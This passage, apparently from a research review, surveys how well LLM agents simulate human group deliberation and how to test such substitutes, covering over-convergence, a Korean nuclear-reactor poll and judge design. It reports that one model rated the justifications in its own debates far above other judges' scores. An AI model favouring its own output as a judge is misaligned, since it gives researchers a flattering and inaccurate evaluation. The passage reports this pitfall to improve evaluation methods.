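A logic puzzle has a correct answer, which may make agents converge when a political question wouldn't. Shao also had agents replay five classroom discussions about using AI in hiring, and the agents converged less than the students did. This is weak evidence because the discussions involved only 20 students.

Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *DEBATE*, using far more data on questions of opinion. They recorded 697 groups of four people discussing 107 topics, then built an agent for each person from that person's background, first opinion and first post. In the groups used for testing, the standard deviation of people's private opinions fell by 0.10 on a 6-point scale. Among agents based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model, it fell by 0.34. The agents moved too readily towards their partners' opinions. Training the model on human discussions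 reduced the fall to 0.06, slightly less than the human figure.

The problem persists in newer models. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol, on Korean policy questions. Groups of six agents started evenly split and debated for three rounds. Depending on the question, 35% to 50% of the GPT-6 Sol agents changed sides, and the transcripts looked respectful and responsive. But for five of the six models, the groups ended, on average, at nearly the same position when each agent could see only its own messages.

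The amount of opinion change also depended on the prompt. Far fewer agents changed sides when the researchers added one line restating an agent's starting position.

Jang and colleagues also compared agents with a real deliberative poll from 2017, on whether South Korea should finish building two nuclear reactors. Among panel members who took a side, support for finishing them was 57% at the start and 59% at the end. The researchers built agents from the records of 498 people who had answered the first survey. The agents' initial support ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model, and all six simulations ended with a majority against the reactors. When the researchers asked the models about the real panel without giving them a persona, all six correctly said that it had recommended finishing the reactors.

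The agents had only five facts about each person and short summaries of the arguments, while the real panel spent three days with experts and moderators. A richer simulation might do better, although *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) gave each model a persona tailored to one participant and exactly the information that participant had seen, and the models still struggled to simulate how people updated their beliefs.

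These errors also affect tests of AI mediators on simulated groups. *SoCRATES* (2026) runs each simulated dispute with and without a mediator, and an LLM rates the agreement on each topic. Its "consensus gain" is the share of the remaining disagreement that the mediator removes:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{S_{\text{with}}-S_{\text{without}}}{1-S_{\text{without}}}$$

Here *S* is the final agreement score, from 0 to 1. A rise from 0.60 to 0.70 gives a gain of 0.25, but if the agents would have reached 0.95 anyway, a rise to 0.97 gives a gain of 0.40. Agents that agree too easily would therefore make the gain very sensitive to small differences in the LLM's ratings.

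Jang and colleagues think simulated deliberation is better used to find arguments that people can then examine. For example, a mediator preparing for a meeting on Market Street could use it to look for objections that nobody has raised yet. That doesn't require the agents to hold opinions in the same proportions as the neighbours.

### Testing a substitute

The basic test is to collect new human ratings and compare them with the substitute's scores. The people, questions and statements should all be absent from the substitute's training data. The sample should include the statements the substitute chose as winners, because it is most likely to have overrated those. Researchers should also measure how closely people's ratings agree with one another, since this limits how accurately any substitute can predict them.

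The equivalent for agent groups is a set of human groups that started from the same opinions. Shao recommends matching participation and scoring between the two, and deciding on the comparison in advance. The agents should also answer without seeing one another's messages, to show how much of their convergence comes from discussion.

When a judge chooses between two statements, it should see them in both orders. Suppose a judge always picks whichever statement comes first. The machine's statement then wins every time if it is always shown first, and about 50% of the time if the order is random, which looks like a close contest. Only repeating each comparison in reverse order reveals that the judge's choices don't depend on the text. Researchers should report how many verdicts changed when the order was reversed, and the win rate among the rest.

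The judge should also be unrelated to the model that wrote the statements. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-6 Sol rated the justifications in its own debates at 2.75 out of 3, while judges from two other companies gave them an average of 1.95. They therefore excluded it as a judge. Several judges from one company aren't independent of one another either. In Han and Kim's study, three Claude models agreed with one another more than three small models from different companies did, although differences in model size may explain some of this.

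Finally, researchers need to check the substitute separately for each group of people. Suppose 80 residents would rate a statement 6 and 20 shopkeepers would rate it 3, and a reward model predicts 6 for the residents and 5 for the shopkeepers. The predicted average of 5.8 is close to the real average of 5.4, even though the model predicts that every shopkeeper would agree with the statement and in fact none would.
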